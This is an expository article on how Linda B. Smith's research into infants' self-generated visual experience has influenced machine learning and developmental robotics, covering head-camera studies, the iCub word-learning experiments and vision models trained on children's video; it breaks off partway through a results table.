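# Linda B. Smith's influence on machine learning and developmental robotics

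## What Smith claims about how infants learn

Linda B. Smith, a developmental psychologist at Indiana University Bloomington, argues that infants learn well partly because their own bodies and actions give them well-structured experience to learn from. She studies how children under three come to see, handle and name things. Her work has drawn interest in machine learning and in developmental robotics, where engineers build robots that gain skills in stages as children do. In 2023 she gave an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Coherence statistics, self-generated experience and why young humans are much smarter*. According to her speaker's biography for the talk, she received her doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 1977, joined Indiana straight afterwards, and has been elected to the National Academy of Sciences and awarded the Rumelhart Prize for theoretical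 work on cognition.

Smith's argument rests on the embodiment hypothesis, which *The Development of Embodied Cognition* defines as the claim that intelligence arises from an agent's interaction with its surroundings through sensing and moving together, which psychologists call sensorimotor activity. Smith wrote the 2005 paper with Michael Gasser, a computer scientist, to offer six lessons from babies to people who build artificial agents. The paper contrasts the hypothesis with an older tradition that treated thinking as reasoning with symbols and gave little attention to the body.

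Smith's later work narrows this to a claim about data. At a workshop recorded in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), she argued that bodily development determines which data infants can get, and that their behaviour creates data from moment to moment. For example, Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues point out in *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* that a crawling baby sees only the floor, and has to stop and sit up to see a face or the toy it was heading for. They describe each new motor skill as opening and closing gates on different parts of the world.

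A neural network, the kind of machine compared with infants here, is a program with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Engineers train it by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how far its output is from a target, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. Often people supply the targets, for instance by labelling photographs. In self-supervised learning, the targets come from the data themselves: the program hides part of a video, for example, and the network predicts the missing part. Researchers then use a downstream test, a separate task such as naming objects, to measure what the network learned. Egocentric video is recorded from the wearer's viewpoint, here usually by a camera on a child's head.

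### What the head cameras recorded

For *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (2015), Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith gave the families of 22 infants, aged 1 to 11 months, a 22-gram camera fixed to a hat. Parents recorded several hours of ordinary waking life without knowing the researchers were interested in faces. The team took one frame every five seconds from more than 100 hours of video, 72,150 in all, and counted a face as present when at least three of four coders agreed. The youngest infants had faces in view for nearly 15 minutes of each recorded hour, and the oldest for about 5 minutes. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) gives the figures as more than 15 minutes under 3 months of age and about 6 near the first birthday.

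Most of the faces the youngest infants saw were within two feet of the camera, roughly the distance at which a newborn can still make out the iris of an adult's eye. More than half of the faces at every age showed both eyes. Three people accounted for about 80% of all the faces in an infant's images.

Jayaraman and colleagues estimate that a three-month-old has been awake for 800 hours and has had a face directly in front of her for about 210 of them. Smith and colleagues later estimated 270 hours of faces, assuming twelve waking hours a day. Both totals are rough, but either way infants spend many hours seeing faces in their first three months.

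The sample was small, and all the families were middle-class and from one county in Indiana. A head camera also records what is in front of the head, which is usually but not always where the infant is looking. The decline in faces seems well supported, since Jayaraman notes that many laboratories have found faces to be rare in the views of older infants. Nikolov (2026), in *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime*, adds that the home-recording studies were cross-sectional, comparing different infants at different ages, and that the fall appears steepest in the first four months.

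Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016), in *From faces to hands*, sampled 143 hours of video from 34 infants between 1 month and 2 years old, and found that faces were common in infants' view early on and other people's hands were common later. Most of those hands were touching an object. Smith put the share for older infants at over 85% in a 2017 summary and at 80% in a 2018 summary. Smith and Slone report that some part of a person is in view as often for two-year-olds as for newborns. The shift from faces to hands comes from changes in the baby's posture and reach, and in what caregivers do in response. *What have we learned about infant visual attention*, a review, gives the same explanation, noting that adults hold young infants who cannot yet move about and so put their own faces in front of them.

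The objects infants see are as unevenly distributed as the faces. *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names* (Clerkin, Hart and colleagues, 2017) examined 147 mealtimes in head-camera video from eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months. Online workers named the objects they could see in 5,775 images. The scenes were cluttered, with a median of eight kinds of object per image, and the workers named 745 kinds in all. Seven kinds, less than 1%, each appeared in more than 1,000 images and together made up a third of all sightings. More than three quarters of the kinds appeared in 25 images or fewer. Among kinds seen at least 238 times, the counts fit a power law, with the number of kinds seen *x* times roughly proportional to *x* to the power −2.44.

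At least half of 16-month-olds understand the name of each of the seven most common objects. Clerkin and colleagues take this as support for their "pervasiveness hypothesis", which holds that when infants see a few objects constantly, those objects become the likely candidates for a name they hear. The evidence is a correlation between what eight infants saw at meals and which words other children understood, so it cannot establish the hypothesis on its own.

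Smith and colleagues offer three possible reasons why such lopsided experience might help infants learn. Infants may ignore the rare objects and so learn from a small, consistent training set. The familiar objects may also make unfamiliar ones easier to pick out, as when an unknown book partly hides a known cup. Finally, the experience may help infants avoid overfitting, which means learning a rule that holds only for the examples seen. A toddler whose cups are all green could conclude that being green makes something a cup, but seeing many green things that are not cups would correct the mistake.

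Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, then added sound to the analysis. In 87 mealtimes from 14 infants, they tracked 40 kinds of object whose names children learn early. On average, an object was in view at 45% of the mealtimes but named at only 7%. When someone did name an object, it was in view at some point in the same mealtime 74% of the time. Clerkin and Smith propose that infants first build a durable visual memory of an object over many meals, and that a name can then attach to this memory after very few pairings. The recordings show that infants receive the kind of input this mechanism would need, but it is still a hypothesis that they use it.

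### Toddlers' hands and the shape bias

After their first birthday, children begin to create close-up views of objects for themselves. Toddlers have short arms and lean in to look, so a held object fills much of their view and blocks out the clutter behind it. Smith and colleagues report that these views often last about four seconds, during which the child's head stays still. The child then does not have to work out where the object ends and its background begins, or which of many things a parent is naming. In *Developing visual environments*, Smith describes an experiment in which toddlers and parents played freely with new objects that had invented names such as "zeebee" and "dodi". The researchers then compared the moments when parents said names that the toddlers learned with the moments when they said names that the toddlers did not learn. According to *What Do Babies Have That Computers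 Don't?*, by the Association for Psychological Science, Smith concludes that children are much more likely to learn an object's name if they hear it while that object dominates their view.

Handling also gives the child varied views of an object. As the child turns a toy over, its image on the eye changes constantly, and the grip of the hand is a clue that all these images belong to one thing. Smith and Slone describe a study that measured this variety by tracking, frame by frame, the orientation of the object's longest axis in the image. The more that orientation varied during play at 15 months, the more object names the child knew at 21 months. This is again a correlation, and children who are generally more dexterous or curious might score well on both. Toddlers also favour particular views, holding an object with its long axis across the line of sight or, less strongly, pointing along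 it. They rotate it between the two, which reveals its three-dimensional shape.

Two-year-olds tend to apply a new object name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. This is called the shape bias. Smith's usual example is a child who hears the word "tractor" while watching a green John Deere tractor at work. From then on, the child will probably call red tractors, antique tractors and even ride-on mowers "tractor", but not a backhoe. Machine-learning researchers would call this one-shot learning, since a single example is enough.

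Smith argues that children learn the shape bias rather than being born with it. One-year-olds learn names slowly and make many errors. As they learn their first object categories, 50 to 150 by some estimates, they come to represent shape in a way that also fits categories they have not yet met, and they then learn new names quickly. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave children of about a year and a half intensive practice with categories organised by shape. The bias appeared 6 to 10 months earlier than usual, according to the Association for Psychological Science, and the children's vocabularies grew faster. Smith and Slone add that late talkers and children with specific language impairment do not develop a robust shape bias, which fits the account but could have other causes.

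### The case put to machine learning

Smith and Slone used these findings to make an argument to engineers. All learning, they argued, depends on both the learning machinery and the training data. Toddlers learn visual categories extremely well, so their learning machinery must be able to exploit the regularities in what they see. Anyone who wants to understand that machinery should therefore study the data. Toddlers' views are nothing like the photographs in machine-vision training sets, which adults framed to suit adult eyes. Smith and Slone also held that machine vision had no counterpart to the toddler's shift from slow to rapid learning and needed many examples for every category. They were describing the systems of 2017, and even then they qualified the claim by citing work on shape bias in neural networks.

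Smith and Slone also argue that the order of visual experience matters. In the visual system, as in a deep network, all input passes through the same lower layers, so months of seeing close-up faces will tune the layers later used to recognise cups and tractors. As evidence, they cite children born with cataracts that surgeons removed within the first 2 to 6 months of life. On many measures the children's sight caught up, but as adults they had a permanent deficit in recognising faces by the overall arrangement of the features, a skill that does not begin to emerge until about age five. Smith and Slone conjecture that the deficit arose because the children had missed seeing faces early on. But cataracts block the view of everything else as well, so the case is better evidence that early sight matters than that faces must come first. A year later, Smith and colleagues still listed the effect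 of seeing faces before objects as an open question.

Smith and Slone then argue that learning a lot about a few things can prepare a learner for everything else. Their evidence comes from newborn chicks that the psychologist Justin Wood raised in controlled surroundings, where each saw a single object moving and turning. The chicks went on to recognise that object from new angles and to generalise to objects they had never seen, provided that their view of the first object had changed slowly and smoothly. Smith and Slone argue that extended experience of one object therefore contains enough information for general recognition, and that some algorithm must be able to extract it. They do not offer the chick as a model of the human visual system.

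Smith and Slone conclude by proposing experiments that vary the structure of training sets as well as the algorithms, to see whether a slow learner turns into a fast one. They concede that machine learning had "made enormous strides" without developmental stages, and that machines which need no tutoring or ordered curriculum are arguably more powerful. Critics had called earlier networks with ordered training sets a form of cheating, but Smith and Slone answer that the idea is right as an account of development. They do not promise algorithms that would win competitions, only new principles of learning. The argument leaves a gap for engineers, because the fact that toddlers can learn from skewed, ordered experience does not establish that they learn better because of it, let alone that a machine would.

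Smith spoke to machine-learning researchers at NeurIPS in 2023. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) lists the talk's three principles: the learner controls the input, the data arrive in a constrained order, and they come in episodes of connected experience. The evidence for the first includes recordings from Bloomington and Chennai, India, in which infants under five months favoured simple, high-contrast patterns such as windows and ceiling fans. "Control" may be too strong a word at that age, since Smith suggests, in Indiana University's account of the research, that parents leave babies where they like to look at things because a contented baby does not fuss.

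The third principle draws on Smith's work with Hadar Karmazyn-Raz. In *Episodes of experience and generative intelligence* (2022), they suggest that people can apply old knowledge in new ways because of the "coherence statistics" of single episodes, meaning how events within one stretch of time are related. One such episode is a meal at which someone names the pizza several times while it is in view. Averaging over months of data would hide this episode.

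The talk's broadest claim underlies all three. Smith describes an alliance between the neural mechanisms that generate the data and those that learn from them. What a toddler knows affects what she reaches for, what she reaches for determines what she sees, and what she sees changes what she knows. *The Statistics of Natural Experience* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) later wrote up Smith's lectures on the subject for machine-learning readers. This cycle is harder for a network to match than the head-camera figures are, because a network trained on a recording of a child's day gets the views the child chose, but nothing it learns can change the next frame.

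## Advice to robot builders and a test on a humanoid robot

Unlike a model trained on recordings, a robot can change what its camera records next by moving. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) quotes the definition of developmental robotics from the field's main textbook, by Angelo Cangelosi and Matthew Schlesinger. They define it as designing robots that acquire behaviour and mental abilities autonomously, using principles taken directly from how children develop. The idea of a machine that learns like a child goes back to Alan Turing, but in *MIMo* (2023), Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues date most serious work to the preceding 20 years. The field was still young when Smith and Gasser offered their advice in 2005.

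### Six lessons from babies

The first lesson, "be multimodal", is to give the robot several senses that respond to the same events at the same time. When a baby turns an apple in her hand, what she sees and what she feels change together. Each sense can then train the other without a teacher, much as in self-supervised learning.

Smith and Gasser illustrate this with transparent containers. The psychologist Adele Diamond had hidden toys under boxes with an opening on one side. Nine-month-olds retrieved the toy more easily from an opaque box than from a transparent one, because they tried to reach straight through the transparent wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith then gave 8-month-olds either opaque or transparent buckets to play with at home, telling the parents only to put the buckets in the toy box. At 9 months, the babies who had played with opaque buckets still failed with transparent boxes,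 while those who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening. Smith and Gasser conclude that the babies had learned through touch which subtle visual cues mark a solid surface. They cite an unpublished manuscript and do not say how many babies took part, so the study is more useful as an illustration than as proof.

Smith and Gasser's advice to "be incremental" means letting the robot's experience change as its abilities grow, instead of fixing the whole training set at the start. For example, babies of 8 to 10 months often look for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. They stop making this error when they begin to move about by themselves, and younger babies whom researchers put in wheeled walkers stopped earlier. Smith and Gasser don't think one could just as well start with a baby that looked, listened, reached and walked from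 the beginning. They cite animal experiments showing, for instance, that opening kittens' eyes early disrupts their sense of smell and its later coordination with vision. But this evidence may not apply to robots, because unlike kittens they did not evolve to receive experiences in a certain order.

"Be physical" means letting the body and its surroundings do work that a programmer might otherwise put into software. Smith and Gasser take their example from robotics: passive walkers, legged machines that can walk down a gentle slope with no controller because their legs swing like a pair of coupled pendulums.

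"Explore" means setting the robot moving without specifying in advance what it should learn. Smith and Gasser describe a study that followed four babies week by week for three months as they learned to reach. Some flailed and had to learn to calm their arm movements, while others sat quietly and had to learn to raise their arms. Each baby moved in its own way until a hand happened to touch a toy, then repeated the movements that had worked. All four ended up reaching in much the same way, but because they had started with different problems, a single reaching lesson designed for all of them would have been wrong for some.

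To follow "be social", a designer has to provide partners who respond to the robot and build on what it does. Parents imitate their babies' sounds, which encourages the babies to repeat them, and match their speech to their actions. One parent showing a child a toy tape measure stretched out the word "pull" while drawing out the tape, then said "round" with each turn while winding it back.

In the last lesson, "learn a language", Smith and Gasser recommend a language whose words are arbitrary and distinct. Most words do not resemble the things they name, and Smith and Gasser suspect that this is useful. A spoon and a ball may share features, but their names have little in common, which helps a learner keep the two categories apart. In simulations by Eliana Colunga, neural networks readily formed general rules such as the shape bias, but not when the words overlapped. Smith and Gasser call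 this only the beginning of an answer.

The lessons describe what kind of experience a designer should arrange for a robot, but they don't include algorithms or specify how many senses the robot needs or how much exploration is enough.

### The "dax" task

One of the examples for "be physical" later became a robot experiment. An experimenter shows a child of 1½ to 2 years two new objects, one at a time, and puts them in separate containers out of the child's sight. The experimenter looks into one container and says, "I see a dax in here." Later the experimenter takes both objects out and asks which is the dax. The child has never seen the object and heard its name at the same time, yet the psychologist Dare Baldwin found that children as young as 24 months could choose correctly.

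Smith and Gasser propose that a child could solve this by linking objects to places, which is simpler than reasoning about which object is in which container and what the speaker means. The child first sees one object on the left and the other on the right, and the containers then stand in the same places. If the child links each object to its place, and the name to the place where the experimenter is looking, the shared place connects the name to the object.

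To test this, the researchers removed the containers. Children played with one object on the right and another on the left. The experimenter then cleared the table, drew the child's attention to one side of the empty surface and said the name. Children consistently linked the name to the object that had been on that side. So location is enough to make the link, although children may also reason about the speaker when they have more information.

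### Posture in the iCub

In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015), including Smith and Cangelosi, turned this explanation into a working model. They proposed that the child remembers the posture its body was in when it attended to a place. An earlier model had also linked names to objects through location, but it did not specify whether location was relative to the body, so it made no prediction about posture.

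The team used the iCub, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a four-year-old, two cameras for eyes and about 4,000 pressure sensors in its skin. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (López, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard in developmental robotics.

The model has three groups of simple units, which Morse and colleagues call fields. One responds to the visual features of objects, mainly colour, and another to words from a speech recogniser. The third responds to posture, meaning the joint angles of the eyes, head and torso. The word and object fields both connect to the posture field, but not to each other.

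Suppose the robot turns left to look at a red ball. The units for "red" and for that posture are active together, and the model links them. If the robot later turns to the same spot, now empty, and hears "modi", the model links the word to the same posture. From then on, hearing "modi" activates the posture units, which activate the units for "red", and the robot turns towards whatever is red. This works even when the ball is somewhere new, because the robot uses the old posture as an internal index and does not have to adopt it again.

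In the robot version of the dax task, the experimenter showed the robot a ball and a cup twice each, one 25 cm left of centre and the other 25 cm right. The experimenter then directed the robot's attention to the empty place where the target object had been and said "modi". After the robot had seen both objects again in their usual places, the experimenter put them together in a new location and said "modi" again. The team ran five experiments with 20 runs each, starting every run from a newly randomised network and testing each network four times.

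The infant experiments involved 64 toddlers aged about 16 months, 16 in each of four conditions. The objects were a cube with coloured beads inside and a toy garlic press. The experimenter presented each one four times, always on its own side, and then hid both in buckets. The experimenter then tapped the bucket with the target inside and said "modi" three times while looking at the child's eyes, not at the bucket. After seeing both objects again, the child had four chances to "get the modi". To change the child's posture for the naming, the parent had a sitting child stand on their lap or a standing child sit down.

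Morse and colleagues also ran an "interference" task, in which the target was in full view during naming but lay where the other object had always been. The child or robot therefore saw the target while in a posture already linked to the other object, and the two cues competed. Guessing between the two objects would be correct 50% of the time.

| Condition | Robot chose the target | Infants chose the target |
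|---|---|---|
| Same posture throughout | 71% | 71% |
| Objects swapped sides during the first showings | 46% | Not run |
| Posture changed for naming | 42% | 41% |
| Interference, same posture | 42% in the text, 36% in a figure caption | Significantly below chance |
| Interference, posture changed for naming | 61% | Higher than with the same posture, but not above chance |

The interference results are the most informative. Standing up hurt the toddlers' performance when the name and the object shared a posture, and helped when the old posture was associated with the wrong object. If standing up had only distracted them, it should have hurt their performance in both tasks. The model had produced this pattern before the team tested posture in infants, so the agreement is more impressive than if the model had been fitted to existing results.

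The agreement between the robot and the infants does not establish that infants use the same mechanism. Morse and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for the effects of posture. For example, any marked change of context might separate one memory from another, and standing up may be one such change. The close match in percentages also depends on a low learning rate in the model, although the overall pattern held at a higher one. The infants showed stronger interference than the robot, whose score was not significantly below chance. The experiments involved teaching only one word for one of two objects, so they provide little evidence about how a child learns hundreds of words. Morse and colleagues leave open whether adults also rely on posture.

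### Uptake in developmental robotics

The iCub study is the clearest documented link between Smith and robotics, because Smith co-wrote it with Cangelosi, who also co-wrote the field's textbook. Robotics also influenced Smith's work. The predictions for the infant experiments came from the robot model, and Smith and Slone cite robotics work on curiosity.

More recent projects draw mainly on Smith's head-camera research. In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) credit the groups of Smith and Chen Yu with using head cameras to study what toddlers have in view, and cite four papers that Smith co-wrote. Head cameras can be intrusive for very young infants, so Vaculinova and Hoffmann estimate the infant's view by simulation. They recorded an actor holding and caressing a newborn-sized doll in eight short scenes, then replayed the movements with a simulated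 caregiver and infant. The program computes what is in front of the infant's eyes and whether each touch comes from the caregiver, the infant or the surroundings. When the caregiver held the infant face to face, the caregiver's head and upper body were consistently in the infant's view. The simulated infant is still passive, so the project reproduces some of a baby's experience but not the learning or exploration that Smith and Gasser recommend.

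Vaculinova and Hoffmann built on MIMo, a simulated infant with vision, touch, balance and a sense of its own joints. Its makers prefer simulation because humanoid robots are expensive and break easily. In *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, López, Lenz and colleagues (2025) made MIMo's body, strength and eyesight develop from birth to 24 months. This is close to the advice to "be incremental", but the paper does not cite Smith, and its stated motivation comes from Piaget and other developmental research.

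*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) comes closer to testing the advice to "explore". It cites a 2005 article on word learning credited to Smith and Esther Thelen, but only as one of several background sources. A simulated robot with wheels and an arm learned to obey commands made of a verb, a colour and an object, such as pushing a red pillar to the left. It trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands. It was rewarded for obeying, for varying its movements, and for curiosity, measured by how much each new sensation changed its internal estimate of its situation.

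The robots with full curiosity succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41% for those without curiosity after the same amount of training. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% with twice as much training, so curiosity made learning much faster but was not necessary for most of the ability.

A counting experiment from Cangelosi's laboratory is less favourable to Smith and Gasser's advice. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) had a robot arm with a camera on its wrist visit between one and ten balls in turn. With only 94 training sequences, a network that also handled the arm's joint positions counted correctly 96.8% of the time, while one using images alone managed 60.6%. Both networks had first trained on ordinary photographs, which lowered the image-only network's score.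 Without that earlier training, the scores were 90.1% and 75.4%.

But the advantage remained when Shangguan and colleagues shuffled the joint positions so that they no longer matched the images, with scores of 96.6% and 90.2%. They conclude that predicting movement helps by constraining what the network learns, not by supplying information about number. This is quite different from vision and touch educating each other. A simpler explanation may be that the network learned to count the images. Each sequence contained one image per ball, and only the network with joint positions had a memory that carried over from one image to the next, so it could have done this.

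The order of examples also mattered. In the version without photographs, random order gave 90.1%, compared with 85.7% for small numbers first and 84.0% for large numbers first, although "be incremental" might suggest starting with small numbers. This comparison tests only the order of examples, since the robot's body and senses stayed the same throughout. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats infancy as a source of useful mechanisms, such as staged constraints and the reuse of skills, rather than as a timetable that robots must follow.

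### How current robot training compares

Two widely used training methods overlap with parts of Smith and Gasser's advice. One is learning from demonstration, in which a person supplies examples of a movement and the robot learns to reproduce them. *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026) describes this as a common approach to teaching robots through social interaction. The method follows the advice to "be social" only in a limited way, because the demonstrations do not depend on what the robot is doing. The paper proposes that the tutor intervene while the robot acts, so that each new movement reflects both the tutor's guidance and the robot's earlier learning. This is much closer to how a parent responds to a baby and builds on what the baby does. Engineers could easily have thought of copying a demonstration without developmental psychology, so the overlap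 is not evidence of Smith's influence.

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and a program scores the results. The robot explores, but usually towards a goal its designer chose, whereas the babies Smith and Gasser describe discover the tasks as well as the solutions. *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (2025) compares infants with a simulated version of Cassie, a two-legged robot that learned to walk through reinforcement learning. Cassie jumped down high drop-offs and recovered from near-falls that no infant could have managed. Infants, however, changed their gait in advance, found other ways past obstacles and avoided those they could not cross. The paper suggests that infants may be "learning to learn", by finding out how to gather the information they need for the next step.

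## Training vision models on what infants see

Recordings leave out the exploring that infants and robots do themselves, but they allow a more direct test of Smith's claim about data, because researchers can train the same network on two sets of images and compare how much it learns from each. Smith and three colleagues at Indiana did this in 2018 with images of what toddlers and their parents saw.

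### Toddlers' views against parents' views

In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Bambach, Crandall and colleagues had 26 toddlers, aged 15 to 24 months, each play with a parent in a room with 24 toys scattered on the floor. Toddler and parent both wore a head camera and an eye tracker, which recorded the session from each person's viewpoint and tracked where they were looking. Coders picked out the frames in which the wearer was looking at a toy, 258,250 from the toddlers and 217,290 from the parents.

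The team cropped each frame around the point of gaze and blurred it towards the edges, because human sight is sharp only near the centre. They then trained some networks on the toddlers' views and others on the parents' views to name the toy the wearer was looking at. All the networks had the same design and had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs from the internet. The team tested whether the networks could name the same toys in 3,072 clean photographs, which showed each toy against a black background from 128 viewpoints.

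The networks trained on toddlers' views did significantly better than those trained on parents' views, whether the crops were narrow or took in the camera's whole field of view. Bambach and colleagues chart the accuracies without giving figures. In the team's first version of the experiment, which had fewer pairs and no eye tracking, networks scored 79.6% with toddlers' views and 73.3% with parents' views, and guessing would have scored about 4%. The toddlers' advantage appeared only when the networks had to recognise the toys in a new setting. When the first version tested networks on further frames from the videos they had trained on, the parents' views came out ahead, by 93.1% to 89.9%, so the toddlers' views were not simply easier to classify.

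Bambach and colleagues traced the advantage to two properties of the toddlers' views and tested each using only toddler data. One was the size of the toys in view. Most toys that parents looked at filled less than 10% of the view, while many that toddlers looked at filled more than 20%. The team split 10,000 toddler frames into a half with larger toys and a half with smaller ones, and the network trained on the larger toys performed better.

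The other property is a mixture of similar and unusual views. Toddlers often saw each toy from similar angles, but they also saw it from a wider range of unusual angles than their parents did. The team compared three training sets of equal size: very similar views, very different views, and a random sample of what the toddlers saw. Training on the random sample worked best, followed by the very different views and then the very similar ones.

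In reviews published by NIPS (now NeurIPS), two referees of *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018) pointed out a weakness in the size result. If the toys in the test photographs were also large, the toddlers' views might have helped only because they looked more like the test images. The team replied with measurements, and one referee was impressed that the networks did so well when toys filled about 75% of the test images but only 13% of the toddlers' views. The problem remains, because toys were smaller in the parents' views, which made those views even less like the test images. Another referee objected that the team had used the test photographs to decide when to stop training, which probably inflated the scores for both groups of networks but does not obviously favour either.

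Tsutsui, Zhi and colleagues later used the same kind of recordings in *Active Object Manipulation Facilitates Visual Object Learning* (2019), sorting toddlers' views by whether the child, the parent or nobody was holding the toy. They gave a simple classifier one to fifty examples of each toy. Views of held toys worked better than views of toys nobody was holding, but who held the toy made no significant difference. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that children learn from views they create themselves, but it is consistent with Smith's broader point that parents also shape what a child sees.

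In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu (2021) tried to reproduce the toddlers' mixture artificially. With 25 images per toy, training on very different views gave about 52% accuracy, and training on very similar ones gave about 32%. A blend of roughly three quarters similar and one quarter different views did better than either, and nearly as well as the toddlers' own data. They then tried the same approach on ordinary photographs of 12 categories, such as buses and horses, and tested the networks on plain, standardised images of the same categories. This time the best blend beat a random sample of the images, which it had not done with the toddlers' views. This is a rare case of a pattern found in toddlers' views leading to a method that worked on ordinary computer-vision data.

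All these networks learned from labels or had earlier training on labelled photographs, which toddlers don't get. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) used neither to train the network in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*. They used recordings of 38 pairs and a self-supervised method that trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to frames close together in time. If a child turns a toy while watching it, the network learns to treat the changing views as the same object. The study used labels only afterwards, when testing recognition of the toys.

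Models trained on toddlers' views again performed better than models trained on adults' views, this time with the same number of training images for each. Yu and colleagues attribute this mostly to toddlers looking for longer at toys they are holding, which gives the method longer runs of images of a single object. Small crops centred on the point of gaze gave an accuracy 8% higher than large crops that, like ordinary head-camera video, did not follow eye movements. If that holds generally, studies that train networks on head-camera video without eye tracking underestimate what a child's visual experience can teach.

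Chen Yu took part in all four studies. According to Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, Yu now leads a network of homes, cafes and other places where robots will live and work beside people, partly to see whether findings about children can help robots learn.

### One child's video as a training set

A play session captures only minutes of the years over which a child learns. SAYCam, a set of recordings published by Sullivan and colleagues, covers a longer period. Three children wore head cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. The collection has 221 hours from a child known as S, 141 from A and 137 from Y.

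Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, used the SAYCam recordings to ask how much a general-purpose network could learn from one child's experience without built-in knowledge of objects. They cut each child's video into 288-second segments and trained a network to identify which segment a frame came from. For the child known as S, the network had to choose among roughly 2,800 segments. Within a segment the camera moves and the light changes, but the room, the people and the toys mostly stay the same. To recognise the segment, the network therefore has to detect things that change slowly, which tend to be the things people have names for.

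After this training, Orhan and colleagues froze each network and used labelled images to train only a simple classifier on top. The networks performed well on 26 categories from S's surroundings and on a separate set of toy videos, and sometimes beat a network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on A's or Y's video also did well on images from S, so they had not just memorised one home.

ImageNet itself was much harder. The networks picked the correct category from its 1,000 options 20.9% of the time after training on S, 18.1% after A and 17.6% after Y. An untrained network scored 1.2%, and one trained on video from all three children scored nearly 25%. These are low scores for machine vision, but the children had probably never seen many of the categories, and the video from each child covers only about a week of what a child sees while awake.

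Orhan and Lake (2023) extended the work with newer self-supervised methods and 200 hours of video from one child. On average across their downstream tests, their best models scored about 70% as high as a strong model trained on ImageNet.

In the same work, Orhan and Lake also trained models on 200 hours of egocentric video from adults and on 200 hours of short YouTube clips, a comparison that bears more directly on Smith's claim. Overall, these models did about as well as those trained on the child's video. They caution that their broad measures could hide finer differences, and that the three collections differ in many ways at once. Still, the result suggests that a child's video is good enough to learn from, but not that it is better than other video.

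SAYCam may not be a fair test of a child's advantage. *The BabyView dataset* (2024), which introduced a later collection, notes that the narrow vertical view of SAYCam's cameras often cut off the children's hands and what they were handling. Large, close views of held toys were what had helped in the toddler experiments. In addition, all three children were first-born, with academic parents who were closely involved in the project.

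Smith's influence on this line of work is modest. The 2020 paper cites six works that she co-wrote, including the head-camera studies of faces and hands, the toddler experiment and the appeal to machine learning with Slone. Orhan and colleagues mention the head-camera collections mainly to explain why they needed a different one, since those recordings sampled many children briefly instead of following a few for years. They also cite Smith's research on how learning names changes which features children notice, as a reason to add language later. The follow-up cites only two of her works. Both studies take their central question from the debate over innate knowledge, and the idea of learning from slow change comes from earlier computational research on vision. Orhan and colleagues do list their networks' lack of a body as a limitation.

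### Whether the order of experience matters

Both SAYCam studies pooled video from across two years of childhood, so they say nothing about developmental order. Smith had already approached the subject of order from the mathematical side as a co-author of Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*. In that work a "teacher" program watches a simple learner and chooses each example it receives. Write *w* for the learner's current settings, *w\** for the ideal ones and *η* for the size of its learning steps. After one more example, the squared distance to the ideal is

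‖*w*(new) − *w\**‖² = ‖*w* − *w\**‖² + *η*²*T*₁ − 2*ηT*₂

*T*₁ measures how strongly the example pushes the learner to change, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the example's difficulty. *T*₂ measures its usefulness, or how well that push points towards the ideal settings. The best example minimises *η*²*T*₁ − 2*ηT*₂. Early on, when steps are large and the learner makes big errors, this favours easy examples. Later it favours useful ones, which are often hard. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a learner taught this way is never slower than one given random examples, and can be exponentially faster.

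They also tried the method on images of toys taken from egocentric video of an infant at play. The teacher chose an order similar to the infant's own, with long runs of views of one object, and the learner improved faster than with a random order. The comparison is suggestive, but the teacher in the strongest version of the method has the ideal settings in advance, which neither a parent nor an infant has.

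Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023), again including Smith, tested developmental order more fully in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*. They used video from three age groups in the Homeview collection of infants' recordings: 41 hours from ten infants aged 2 to 4 months, 42 hours from ten aged 6 to 8 months, and 40 hours from nine aged 10 to 12 months. They also had 25 hours from adults who wore the same camera at home.

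The main model learned to fill in the missing parts of 16-frame video clips that were 90% hidden. Training had three stages of 5,000 steps each. In developmental order, the model saw the youngest infants' video first and the oldest infants' last. Sheybani and colleagues compared this with the reverse order, a random mixture of ages in every stage, and a condition that began with adult video. According to the paper's text, the adult condition then moved on to the two older infant groups, but labels in a chart show adult video throughout. The team ran each condition three times, using a different third of the video each time, so each run used about 13 hours of video per age group.

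The downstream tests included recognising simple actions in egocentric clips and a wider range of activities in YouTube videos. The table shows one measure of performance, which is how often the clip that the model represents as most similar to a given clip shows the same action. An untrained model scored 10.1% on the egocentric clips and 10.7% on the YouTube videos.

| Order of training video | Egocentric clips, after stage 1 | Egocentric clips, after stage 3 | YouTube, after stage 1 | YouTube, after stage 3 |
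|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 14.9% | 21.8% | 19.3% | 24.2% |
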